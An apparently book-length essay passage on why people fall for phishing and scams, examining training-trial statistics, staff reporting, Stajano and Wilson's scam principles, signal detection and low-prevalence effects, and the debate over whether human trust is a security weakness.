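Most organisations that run simulated phishing have years of records but no untrained group for comparison. Because clicking a simulated phishing email triggers the training, the people who receive it differ from everyone else before it begins.

Imagine a firm where 80% of the staff are cautious and click on 5% of messages, while the other 20% are hurried and click on 30%. Anyone who clicks sees a training page, which has no effect. In the first round, 10% of the staff click, and six in ten of them are hurried. In the next round, the people who saw the page click 20% of the time and everyone else clicks about 9% of the time. Although the page did nothing, one manager could conclude that training more than doubles the risk, and another could point out that 80% of those who failed and received training passed the next test.

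*Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns that an American university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one message clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for employees who had not clicked.

The researchers then estimated how much a click, together with the training page that followed it, changed the chance of clicking on the next message. The answer depended heavily on the method:

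- Comparing each employee with his or her own average gave a fall of 8.8 percentage points. This is a statistical illusion. With only about ten messages per person, a click raises the person's own average, so the other messages look like an improvement.
- Comparing clickers with non-clickers, with an adjustment only for which message came next, gave a rise of 11.6 points.
- Allowing for lasting differences between employees cut the rise to 1.4 points.
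- Allowing for those differences and also for the way that earlier clicks determine who gets trained gave a rise of 7.1 points.

Hydari and colleagues consider the last two figures plausible bounds. They attribute most repeat clicking to differences between employees, but think that clicking and landing on a friendly page also makes people slightly more likely to click again, perhaps because nothing bad happened. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were a little more likely to click next time than those who closed it quickly.

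I find the first part of this more convincing than the second. Every employee who clicked saw a training page, so no statistical method can show what effect the same click would have had without one. The hospital trial had the comparison these records lack, and its training pages slightly reduced clicking. In the 15-month trial, training pages slightly increased it.

The rise almost disappeared when the university's page told people how to report the next message and also either used emotional language or explained the mental shortcut behind the mistake. But the university used each design in a particular campaign and did not assign designs at random, so something else about those campaigns may be responsible.

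### One click among many

Suppose training does cut the click rate from 10% to 8%, which is about what the hospital trial supports. Whether that matters depends on how many people the attacker writes to. If each of *n* recipients clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them clicks is

P(at least one click) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Recipients | Click rate 10% | Click rate 8% |
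|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 57% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 99.98% |

When a message goes to a hundred people, the training makes practically no difference to whether at least one of them clicks. The firm would have to get its click rate under 0.7% to bring the chance of at least one click below one half. No trial has come close to that rate, except with messages that hardly anyone falls for even without training.

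The formula also applies to one person who receives many messages, and the hospital's data provide a test of its assumption that clicks are independent. Employees received about seven and a half messages each, with an average click rate of 12.7%. The formula predicts that 64% of them would click at least once, and 56% did. The prediction is too high because some people click repeatedly while others never do, but it is close enough to show that many employees may eventually click even when the monthly click rate is low.

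The table understates one benefit of training. Among a hundred recipients, training cuts the expected number of clicks from ten to eight, and if every click means a computer to clean or a password to reset, the firm saves a fifth of that work. If an attacker needs Maria in particular, because she can approve payments, the top row of the table applies, and training removes a fifth of the risk. Training helps least when the attacker needs only one click and it can come from any employee.

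### Staff as detectors

Having many recipients also helps the defender, because only one of them has to notice the message and report it. The company in the 15-month trial gave employees a button for reporting suspicious email. About 10% of the reports of simulated messages arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker wrote to 100 people at a firm, between 8 and 25 of them would report the message, and at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. The formula above puts that chance at 93% for 25 reports but only 57% for 8, so "very probably" is too strong for the low end of the range.

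The reports were also useful. About 68% were correct, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. Software sorted them first, so the IT department had only about one and a half emails a day to check, even though some 21,000 people at the company had the reporting button. Reporting did not decline over the 15 months. In the last five months, employees made 918 reports of real phishing. By searching for similar emails, the company linked these reports to 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 messages.

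An early report is most valuable if it comes before anyone has clicked. Rozema and Davis write in their summary that the first report came before the first click in 36% to 55% of cases, counting each message sent to each of the three training groups as one case. In their detailed results, however, they give 53% overall and between 29% and 75% depending on the group. Only 17 messages had both a click and a report, so the data don't support an estimate more precise than "about half the time". When the report came first, it typically preceded the first click by about 30 minutes, which is how long the firm would have had to remove the message from other inboxes before anyone clicked. A report that comes after the first click can still prevent further clicks.

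Training staff to report might therefore be a better aim than training them never to click, but there is little evidence so far that training increases reporting. In the trial at the financial technology firm, trained employees reported 9.7% of messages and untrained ones 8.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The Swiss company promised a box of chocolates for each correct report, but reporting did not increase. Some interviewees said they reported messages because it was part of their job, not for the chocolate.

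Telling people that their report was correct looked more promising in the 15-month trial, where those who received this feedback went on to report more. But if employees who were due to get feedback had only ever reported harmless emails, the researchers moved them into the comparison group. This left that group with more people who were bad at spotting phishing, which may explain some of the difference.

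### What a click rate leaves out

Clicking a phishing link does not always lead to a breach. In the 15-month trial, 32% of employees clicked at least once, and 25% went on to submit login details or enable a malicious attachment. Nobody checked whether the passwords were real, and some people may have typed nonsense to see what happened. The hospital trial counted only clicks. The harm from a click depends on what the login system accepts and what the account can access, and these trials did not vary either.

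Click rates are also a poor measure of how often real attacks succeed. The hospital set its email filter to let the simulated messages through, but the filter would have stopped some real ones. Security software also sometimes opens links automatically, and the records can show this as a click by the employee.

People in the untrained groups had already heard of phishing. Everyone at the hospital took the annual course, and the companies in both Lain trials already ran awareness programmes. So these trials measure what another lesson adds for people who have had several, and a first lesson could help much more. At the 20 European companies, new employees made up less than 10% of the staff during hiring periods but accounted for about 25% of the failures. They may have lacked training or not yet known what a normal email from their new employer looks like.

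All of these trials used email, mostly messages that an attacker could send to a whole workforce. We can learn little from them about phone calls from someone who has researched the victim, or about whether a short warning about such calls would help.

Researchers have tested other kinds of training much less. Ho and colleagues can't rule out that training would work far better if a live instructor explained each person's mistake, though this would cost more. Lain and colleagues suggest replacing surprise tests with announced drills, in which people practise reporting an email labelled as a test. In a field experiment with 355 people, listed in the appendix of Hydari and colleagues' paper, training people to pause and pay attention to a message worked better than teaching them rules for spotting fakes or giving them no training.

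## Why can careful people still be deceived?

Careful people can be deceived when the deception passes the checks they make. In one televised scam, a man posing as a police officer visits a pub, warns the barman about counterfeit money in the area, and demonstrates a detector pen that writes green on genuine banknotes and grey on fakes. The pen he leaves with the barman is an ordinary green marker. Later a woman asks for change for three fake £20 notes. The barman tests all three, sees green each time, and gives her £60.

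Stajano and Wilson (2009) explain in *Understanding scam victims* that businesses trusted the fake detector pen because they had come to rely on real ones. The barman took more care than many people would, but the scammer had supplied the pen he used for the check.

### Seven principles from staged scams

Frank Stajano is a computer security researcher at Cambridge, and Paul Wilson is a conjuror and an expert on cheating. Wilson co-wrote and presented *The Real Hustle*, a BBC programme whose presenters performed scams on members of the public in front of hidden cameras and then gave the money back. From several hundred of these scams, Stajano and Wilson (2011), in *Understanding Scam Victims*, drew seven principles:

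- **Distraction:** people absorbed in what interests them miss everything else.
- **Social compliance:** society trains people not to question authority.
- **Herd:** suspicious people relax when everyone around them seems to be taking the same risk.
- **Dishonesty:** victims who have done something shady themselves are afraid to complain.
- **Kindness:** most people want to help.
- **Need and greed:** a hustler who knows what someone wants can steer them with it.
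- **Time:** people in a hurry decide by quicker methods that involve less reasoning.

The jewellery shop scam relies on social compliance. A woman is buying an expensive necklace with cash when two men posing as plainclothes police arrest her and tell the jeweller that she is a well-known fraudster. They take the cash and the necklace as evidence, promising to return the necklace, and the jeweller is grateful. Stajano and Wilson call social compliance the foundation of phishing, because banks order their customers to type in passwords and customers get used to obeying. They add that a bank's security department may tell customers never to click on links in emails while its marketing department sends them emails containing links.

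Three-card monte illustrates the herd principle and shows how little it can help to know the trick. The operator shuffles three cards face down, and players bet on which one is the winner. Most of the crowd work for the operator. Some of them win, which makes the game look honest, and others lose on easy rounds, which makes the victim feel clever. Many people think they can beat the game because they know the sleight of hand that switches the cards. But if a player picks the right card, an accomplice bets more and the operator accepts only the larger bet, so the victim can place only losing bets.

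A fake recruitment agency got bank details and passport numbers from applicants who were distracted by the prospect of a job. It also asked them to choose a four-digit code to protect their data, and since many people memorise only one such number, some gave away their bank card PIN.

Many scams combine several principles. In one, a woman befriends a barman, then phones to say she has lost a £3,500 diamond ring and will pay £200 to whoever found it. A customer has the ring. The barman tells him the reward is £20, haggles, and pays him £50 from the till, expecting to keep the rest of the £200. The ring cost £5, and the woman never comes back. The barman believes he has to act quickly or lose the money, and his lie about the reward gives him a reason to keep quiet.

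Stajano and Wilson acknowledge that this work began as a television show, not a controlled experiment. The producer also cut at least one person who wasn't fooled, a woman who worked with the police to help fraud victims. At the recruitment agency, she refused to write down anything that could compromise her, and Wilson protested against her removal from the programme. Her case is slight evidence that experience can protect people. The scams clearly can work on ordinary members of the public, but we can't tell from the programme how often they do.

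The psychologist Robert Cialdini had already found similar patterns by doing undercover research on salespeople. Huang and Zhu (2023), in *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security*, list his six principles of influence with examples from computer attacks: reciprocity, social proof, authority, liking, scarcity, and commitment and consistency. Authority and social proof are Stajano and Wilson's social compliance and herd principles under other names, and scarcity is close to their time principle. Their seven principles do not include commitment, which an attacker exploits by getting a small favour first and then asking for more. A third team interviewed victims of postal scams and analysed the letters, and its list was also much like Stajano and Wilson's. Since such different methods produced similar lists, the patterns are probably real, though none of this research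 measures how strong each one is.

Cialdini's principles of persuasion are hard to use as warning signs because honest messages use them too. Most of the salespeople he studied were not criminals, and a real IT desk has authority and sets deadlines. In *Alexa, What's a Phishing Email?*, a study of training delivered by a voice assistant, participants were overly suspicious of genuine emails. One rejected a real message from a mayor's office because it used authority.

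### How suspicious should a reader be?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how to make decisions when the evidence is unclear and mistakes in either direction are harmful. *The Effect of Decentralized Behavioral Decision Making on System-Level Risk* (Kaivanto, 2014) applies it to phishing. Trusting a phishing message is a miss, and rejecting a genuine message is a false alarm.

The reader's evidence is everything noticeable about the message, such as its sender, wording and timing. The likelihood ratio of that evidence is the chance of seeing it if the message is an attack, divided by the chance of seeing it if the message is genuine. The reader must combine this with how common attacks are. By Bayes' rule,

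P(attack | evidence) / P(genuine | evidence) = likelihood ratio × P(attack) / P(genuine).

Trusting the message has an expected cost of P(attack | evidence) times the cost of a miss. Rejecting it has an expected cost of P(genuine | evidence) times the cost of a false alarm. If correct decisions cost nothing, the reader does best to reject the message only when

likelihood ratio > [P(genuine) / P(attack)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

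(Kaivanto's version also allows for the cost of correct decisions, such as the time an employee spends reporting a real attack.)

Suppose that one message in 1,000 is an attack and that missing an attack does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold likelihood ratio for distrusting a message is then 999 × 1/100, or about 10. A message with a ratio of 5 looks suspicious, but the odds are still about 200 to 1 that it is genuine, so the reader should trust it.

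This rule catches more attacks when attacks look less like genuine messages. Suppose the reader gives every message a suspicion score. Genuine messages average 0 and attacks average 2, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio of a score *x* is then e^(2*x* − 2), which reaches the cut-off of 10 at a score of about 2.15. Because the average attack scores only 2, the best possible rule catches about 44% of attacks. It also wrongly rejects about 1.6% of genuine messages.

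A stricter reader would catch more attacks but do worse overall. The table compares three policies for 100,000 messages, 100 of which are attacks, counting each miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Policy | Attacks missed | Genuine messages rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust everything | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Reject scores above 2.15 | 56 | about 1,570 | about 7,170 |
| Reject scores above 1 | 16 | about 15,850 | about 17,440 |

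The reader with the cut-off at 1 catches 84% of attacks but does worse than someone who trusts everything, because that reader also discards a huge number of genuine messages. This ranking depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad, which is plausible for someone who can approve large payments, the cut-off at 1 would be almost exactly right.

Real people probably trust slightly more than the best rule recommends. Kaivanto reworks the calculation with prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose when outcomes are uncertain. In its standard form, how bad a loss feels is proportional to the loss raised to the power 0.88, so a loss 100 times as large feels only about 58 times as bad. In the example above, this would raise the threshold from 10 to about 17 and cut the share of attacks caught from 44% to about 33%. The 0.88 comes from laboratory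 experiments, so the size of the shift for someone reading email is uncertain.

### What an attacker can change

So far the example has treated the attacker as fixed, but attackers can influence most of the quantities in it. The most important is the distance between the average attack and the average genuine message. With the same costs and the same share of attacks, the best possible rule performs like this:

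| Distance in standard deviations | Attacks caught | Genuine messages rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 4% | 0.25% |

When attacks look this similar to genuine mail, the best rule lets 96% of them through, since catching more would mean rejecting too many genuine messages. In Kaivanto's model, the attacker's skill and effort make attacks harder to tell from genuine mail, and the recipient's experience makes them easier to spot. He cites an experiment in which people were 4.5 times as susceptible when the message appeared to come from someone they recognised. The ploy also has to suit the recipient. For example, news of a lottery win won't tempt a devout Muslim, for whom gambling is forbidden.

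Attackers also adapt to the advice people are given. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, traces this with web addresses. Early fake sites often had bare numbers for an address, so experts told people to distrust those. Attackers moved to misspelled names in which, for example, a digit replaced a similar-looking letter. When experts warned about those too, attackers used addresses that contained the bank's real name in the wrong place, which could fool people who had learned to look for the name. By then, people had to know how computers parse an address to follow the advice. They also had to learn exceptions, since some real banks used addresses that did not contain their names.

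Several of the hustlers' principles can be understood as changing the terms in the formula. A message that threatens to close an account within the hour makes a false alarm, or rejecting a genuine message, seem more harmful. If the reader believes a false alarm is five times as harmful as before, the threshold rises from 10 to 50, and the share of attacks caught falls from 44% to 17%. Social compliance can work in the same way, because refusing a real police officer has consequences. The herd principle makes an attack seem less likely. Distraction works differently, by reducing how much evidence the reader collects.

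The attacker can also send fewer messages. If attacks fall from one message in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the threshold rises to 100 and the best rule catches only about 10% of the attacks.

### Why people miss rare targets

Experiments confirm that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. Reducing the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets people missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People miss some targets in such tasks because they get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button and press it too soon.

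The effect can be extreme for very rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game about finding illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Studies have also found the effect in professionals, including radiologists and airport screeners, and *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals fail to detect fake identity documents when these are rare.

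In *Hacking The Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock tested whether people are worse at catching email attacks when the attacks are rare. Participants did simulated clerical work involving 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock warn of a "prevalence paradox", in which better automatic filters let fewer attacks through, which makes people worse at catching those that remain.

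Filters still help despite the paradox. In the example with 100,000 messages, a filter that removes nine in ten attacks leaves ten, and a reader who adjusts perfectly misses nine of them. Without the filter, the reader would have missed 56. The filter cuts successful attacks by about 84%, which is less than the 90% one might expect but still a large improvement.

Most evidence from search tasks other than detecting attacks suggests that when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report them. Sawyer and Hancock instead describe the effect as a decline in people's ability to detect attacks. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from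 other objects did not reliably change. This estimate of the shift is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can mean that weak results went unpublished.

As targets become rarer, the best decision rule misses a larger share of them, so a person who does the same may be responding sensibly, though not necessarily by the right amount. If an airport screener looking for bombs shifts as much as a student looking for shapes on a screen, the shift will be far too large, given the harm a missed bomb can do.

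Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right, so laboratory studies may exaggerate what happens in workplaces without such feedback. Without feedback, some classification tasks produce the opposite result. When blue dots became rare in one experiment, people started to call purplish dots blue. It is hard to say which kind of task email resembles, because an employee who answers a genuine message usually finds out that it was genuine, but one who answers a fake may find out nothing. Maria landed in her real inbox, so as far as she could tell, she had been right to trust the message.

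Researchers have struggled to reduce the low-prevalence effect. For example, showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at made no difference. Planting extra targets works better. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of displays contained one. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 displays with known targets. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared among the planted ones. The researchers concluded that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common.

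Simulated phishing messages are similar planted targets, so the result fits the Swiss trial, in which a reminder that phishing exists worked about as well as a lesson. If the comparison holds, a fake message about vacation policy will do little to help staff recognise a fake login page. But finding a letter on a screen is very different from reading email, and even people who do well on a test that uses emails may not do well in ordinary life. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave people a phishing detection task and compared their scores with logs from a long-running study of their computer habits. The scores were unrelated to whether malicious software or files turned up on their computers.

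### The presumption of honesty

People are also poor at detecting lies in general. O'Reilly's encyclopedia entry *Deception Detection Accuracy* reports that people correctly judge whether someone is lying 53% to 54% of the time in experiments where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 54% figure comes from a meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo. For a judge who favors neither answer, 54% accuracy corresponds to a distance of only 0.2 standard deviations between lies and truths, a tenth of the distance in the phishing example.

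Most people who judge whether others are lying lean towards belief. The communication researcher Timothy Levine defines truth bias as a tendency to presume that a message is honest whether or not it is. Suppose half the statements in an experiment are lies, and a judge calls 60% of all statements honest and is right 54% of the time. This judge must have recognised 64% of the truths but only 44% of the lies.

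The tendency to believe people looks like a fault partly because the experiments contain so many lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), which reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data, examines the effect of making half the statements lies. If only one statement in 1,000 were a lie, the judge in the example would be right about 64% of the time, while someone who believed every statement would be right 99.9% of the time.

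Levine (2014) built truth-default theory on this bias. According to the theory, people normally presume that what others tell them is basically honest, which serves them well because it makes communication efficient. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, he asks readers to imagine a world without this default, where everyone would have to assess every piece of incoming information and would get bogged down in uncertainty.

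If Levine is right, people assess messages for suspicion less often than in the signal detection example. There, the reader scores every message and then decides, but someone who presumes honesty may never score the message at all. That would fit the Swiss employees who knew the rules but clicked because phishing was not on their minds. Maria might have been able to spot the fake page if someone had asked her whether it was fake.

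### The cost of being careful

Checking takes time, and people have other things to do. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, whom Stajano and Wilson quote, wrote that organisms generally "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough, rather than search for the best one. An employee who reads a message, finds nothing obviously wrong and gets on with the work is satisficing. Most of the time, a full investigation would lead to the same decision.

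Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that ignoring most security advice can be rational. He had previously estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year. That is 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online, or less than three minutes' pay at the US minimum wage. Any anti-phishing advice that takes longer than that to follow each year takes up time worth more than the losses it could prevent. If each of those adults spent one minute a day checking web addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, about 265 times the losses.

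He makes the same point using only time. If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours recovering, then advice on avoiding it saves time only if following the advice takes each user less than one second a day.

The benefit to an individual can be smaller still, because banks usually refund stolen money. US rules limited a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers to $50 if they reported the loss within two days. Many warnings are also false alarms. Browsers warn users when a site's security certificate has expired or doesn't match its name, but Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Nearly all the warnings came from legitimate sites with mistakes in their certificates.

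Herley thinks that most of the advice would make people safer, but that its authors have treated users' time as free. His figures apply to consumers in 2009 and to advice they were not already following, so they do not show what would happen if people gave up precautions they already take, which might increase losses.

The calculation can also come out differently for an employer. Suppose a firm has 100 employees whose time costs $30 an hour. One minute of checking per employee each working day costs the firm about $12,500 a year. If a breach would cost $500,000 and the checking lowers the yearly chance of one by five percentage points, the firm avoids an average of $25,000 a year in losses. The trials of training give little reason to expect that large a drop. But because employees do the checking while the firm bears most of the loss, skipping a check may be sensible for an employee even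 when it is bad for the firm.

### The case that people are hard to fool

Some psychologists think this picture makes people look too trusting. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues proposed that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. They reasoned that people depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies, so communication could remain worthwhile only if listeners had some protection.

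Hugo Mercier, one of the team, later collected the evidence in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), which reports that people compare messages with what they already believe and trust a source more if it seems competent and well-meaning. In his book *Not Born Yesterday*, he goes further, arguing that "by default we veer on the side of being resistant to new ideas". According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, he thinks attempts at mass persuasion by politicians, advertisers and religious leaders almost never change public opinion much, and that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. A reviewer of the book, in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, accepts that scholars have exaggerated people's gullibility but doubts that this makes successful deception rare.

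Shieber (2023) argues in *An Idle and Most False Imposition* that the theory of epistemic vigilance can't be true, because more than fifty years of experiments show that people are not very good at detecting deception, honesty or competence in others. He suggests that people pay more attention to a speaker's social status than to whether the speaker is truthful. This would help explain why so many scams involve someone dressed as a police officer, although scammers would also choose that costume if victims simply feared arrest.

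A defender of vigilance can reply that lie detection experiments typically ask people to judge strangers on claims they cannot check. Those conditions remove the background knowledge and sense of who is trustworthy that Mercier says people rely on. This is a reasonable explanation of why people might do poorly in the laboratory without being gullible, but showing that they do well elsewhere requires testing them on lies they have the knowledge to catch.

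Levine and Mercier also seem to disagree about people's default response, which Levine describes as presuming honesty and Mercier as resisting new ideas. Part of this disagreement disappears once we separate honesty from accuracy. Levine's experiments are about whether people think a speaker is sincere, while much of Mercier's evidence is about whether they change their minds. Someone whose uncle recommends a miracle cure can be sure he is sincere and still doubt that it works.

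Phishing rarely depends on changing anyone's mind. Maria already believed that her firm had an IT desk, that mailboxes sometimes need upgrades, and that logging in means typing a password. The message was plausible, and its apparent source was competent and had no reason to harm her, so it passed the checks that Mercier describes. The lie was about who had sent it. People who strongly resist strange claims can still be easy to fool with an ordinary request from a familiar name.

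If Mercier is right that people are too hard to influence, they may also resist security advice, particularly from a department whose previous warnings were mostly false alarms.

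## Is openness to deception a defect or part of how people work?

When Maria typed her password into the fake page, she was doing what a colleague seemed to want, on a page she thought she knew. She does both every day, and her work depends on it. Critics of the weakest-link saying often build on this point, and their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The traits that attackers exploit, such as trust, helpfulness, deference and quick judgement, are the ones that let people work together.
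2. Removing these traits would cost more than it would save.
3. A system that stays secure only if its users lack these traits is badly designed.
4. So when an attacker deceives a user, the defect is in the system and not in the user.

Few writers defend all of this, and some of the steps are much better than others.

### Do people need the traits that attackers use?

Some workplaces punish people socially for being careful. Sasse and colleagues interviewed 17 people about passwords, ten of them at BT, and found that many regarded sharing a password as a sign of trust. Refusing to share one therefore implied distrust of a colleague, as did locking the screen before leaving the desk. People with good password habits were seen as "paranoid" or "pedantic", and even saw themselves that way. An employee who was suspicious of every request would be harder to deceive, but colleagues would struggle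 to work with her.

But the premise doesn't cover everything attackers exploit. Stajano and Wilson's list of what hustlers exploit includes kindness and respect for authority, but also greed and dishonesty, and a pub would run well without a barman who tries to cheat a customer out of a reward. People can also be helpful in safer ways, as when a clerk phones a colleague back before sending him a file.

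How useful trust is also depends on how many messages are honest. Take the costs from the earlier phishing example, in which trusting an attack does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a genuine message, and imagine a reader who can't tell the two apart at all. If a share *a* of messages are attacks, trusting everything costs 100*a* per message on average, and rejecting everything costs 1 − *a*. Trust is the better policy as long as

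100*a* < 1 − *a*, or *a* < 1/101.

If one in 1,000 messages is an attack, trusting every message does this reader about a tenth as much harm as rejecting every message, but rejecting them all becomes the better choice when attacks reach one in 20. The case for trust therefore depends on filters and on most people being honest, and it could fail if attacks became common.

### What would it cost to remove them?

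ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests* quotes an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) who questioned attempts to stop people clicking links: "is it what you want?" The official pointed out that clicking links is part of the job, and that staff who considered every email in depth would have no time left for work.

A public campaign called Take9 nevertheless advises people to pause for nine seconds before they click. In *Why Take9 Won't Improve Cybersecurity*, Schneier asks whether this applies to every text message and every link on a web page, and doubts that anyone tested the idea on real users. An employee who clicks 100 links a day would spend 15 minutes a day pausing. In the earlier example of a firm with 100 employees whose time costs $30 an hour, that comes to $187,500 a year. If a breach costs $500,000, the pauses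 would have to cut its yearly chance by 37.5 percentage points to pay for themselves.

But most people who favour training want to teach a few specific habits, not abolish trust. Suppose the same employees pause only twice a day, before typing a password into a page they reached from an email or changing the account a payment goes to. The cost falls to $3,750 a year, and a cut of 0.75 percentage points would cover it. The premise is convincing when applied to removing a whole trait, but it is little help in judging whether a narrow habit is worth teaching.

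### When is it the system's fault?

In a published exchange with Hallas in *People in Security*, the security adviser Wendy Nather argues that when users keep falling for phishing, "what this really shows is the inadequacy of cybersecurity design". Her example is the web, which its builders designed around clicking on links, while the most popular security advice is not to click on them. Schneier similarly thinks it is hopeless to train people not to click after two decades of teaching them that links are there to be clicked. Help Net Security's *Why I’m done calling humans the weakest link* argues that if a single mistaken click can bring down a network, the problem is the system.

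This doesn't hold as a general rule, because whether a design is bad depends partly on whether a better one was available. Roads are safe only if drivers do things that don't come naturally, such as checking a blind spot before changing lanes. People didn't conclude from this that cars were badly designed, at least until manufacturers could fit blind-spot sensors at a reasonable price.

Nather herself gives reasons to think that a better design often isn't available to the firm that needs it. She mentions suppliers who refuse to repair a flaw unless the customer pays for it as custom work, and old systems that no one can change without years of steady investment. She isn't sure that most organisations can achieve effective security. A firm that can't fix a bad design may have no better option than to ask its staff to be careful.

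### The case for calling it a weakness

Bruce Hallas, who hosts a podcast on the human factor in security, took the other side in the exchange with Nather. He argues that the brain developed mental shortcuts to save energy when food was scarce. The shortcuts served hunter-gatherers well, but stressed employees with too much information now apply them to unfamiliar security decisions. In his view, this makes the shortcuts "a vulnerability", and quite possibly the greatest weakness within the human side of security.

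Hallas concedes that the shortcuts were useful, and he rejects the assumption behind most awareness campaigns that people who receive information will weigh the pros and cons and act on it. So he considers people weak but doesn't expect lectures to make them stronger. His account of the brain is loose (he writes of a "lizard brain"). More importantly, he says almost nothing about how well the shortcuts serve employees now, when nearly all their messages are genuine. His verdict also depends on measuring weakness by how often people make risky choices, a condition he states openly. As we saw with the breach records, we can learn little from that count without knowing the number of attempts.

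His view has more support than he gives it. Susceptibility differs from person to person. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review of research, reports that how trusting people habitually are affects how they respond to simulated phishing messages. Some employees in the hospital trial never clicked, which was only partly luck, and presumably they still cooperated with their colleagues. If so, people can be hard to deceive and still be good to work with.

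A trait can also be inherent, and even useful, and still be a limitation. People naturally see badly in the dark, and eyes built for the night might well be worse by day, but a driver who forgets this limitation is dangerous. So the conclusion that the user has no defect does not follow from the premises. This does not settle what to do about the limitation. Towns put up street lamps and manufacturers fit headlights, but driving instructors also teach people to slow down at night.

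The last worry is that people who hear that everything is the designer's fault will stop trying. The BT research shows signs of this. Most users Sasse and colleagues interviewed knew they were breaking the rules but did not expect to be held to account. Among senior staff, ignoring the password rules could become a sign of rank. But the interviewees also called the rules unrealistic, so it is hard to tell whether they needed stricter enforcement or better rules.

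### What counts as a vulnerability

Part of this dispute is about what "vulnerability" means. In security, a vulnerability is a weakness that some threat can exploit, so whether something counts as one depends on the threat and the rest of the design. A random four-digit code gives little protection to a file that a thief can copy, because a computer can try all 10,000 codes almost at once. The same code works well on a bank card that locks after three wrong guesses, because the thief has only a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it.

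Human traits work the same way. A receptionist's habit of holding the door for strangers with their hands full is polite in a library but a vulnerability in a laboratory that stores dangerous samples. Maria's habit of typing her password into a familiar-looking page gets her to her inbox every morning. It is a vulnerability of her firm's system because the firm's login accepts that password from anyone.

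People usually call something a defect when it fails to do what its owner needs. By that standard, Maria's habit isn't a defect, because it nearly always serves her well. So Nather can say nothing is wrong with Maria, and Hallas can call her habit a vulnerability, without contradicting each other.

Calling openness to deception a defect doesn't determine the remedy either. An article in the online magazine Slate criticises the journalist Christopher Mims for calling people "a critical, unpatchable weakness". Yet Mims wanted better email filters and closer monitoring for malicious software, and the article also suggests, among other things, tools that flag messages from strangers and isolate downloaded files. The Slate writer isn't certain whether it matters if the person who builds a filter thinks users are idiots. A "healthy cynicism" about how easily people are deceived probably suits a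 security engineer, but engineers who think of people as faulty code may understand them too poorly to build anything that helps them.

Apart from the dispute over words, people disagree about how far anyone can reduce susceptibility to deception, what that would take, and who should do the work. Trials of training provide evidence on how far it can be reduced. Much of the argument since 1999 has been about who should do the work.

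### How researchers shifted responsibility to designers

Adams and Sasse's *Users Are Not the Enemy* examined password use through 139 questionnaire responses, about half of them from one technology company, and interviews with 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down in some form, and half used linked passwords, such as a name followed by 1, then 2, then 3. Security staff took such behaviour as proof of carelessness, but the users said it helped them cope with rules that made them remember many passwords and keep changing them.

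Adams and Sasse described a vicious circle. Security departments distrusted users and told them as little as possible. Uninformed users made mistakes, which confirmed the departments' distrust. The departments responded with stricter rules that took even more effort to follow.

The study is less one-sided than its title. It found that users knew far too little about security. One employee thought a stranger would have little chance of guessing his wife's maiden name, and nobody had told him how password cracking works. At the construction firm, where threats were plain to see, users took exemplary care of their own passwords. Adams and Sasse wanted designers to change the mechanisms, but they also wanted firms to tell users more, which is a kind of training. (Their evidence is what people reported about themselves, and they did not measure whether any of these habits led to a breach.)

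Two years later, Sasse and colleagues objected that the phrase "weakest link" implies that users are to blame. They compared it to the "human error" thinking that had held back the design of safety-critical systems until the late 1980s. At BT the average employee had 16 passwords, and the researchers concluded that passwords suited neither human memory nor the work. They still advised firms to punish insecure behaviour, whether or not it led to a break-in, and to let other staff know about it.

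This is partly fair, because two employees who tape their passwords to their screens are equally careless even if a thief uses only one of the passwords. But punishing people for breaking a rule is reasonable only if they could have followed it, and much of the BT research shows that they could not.

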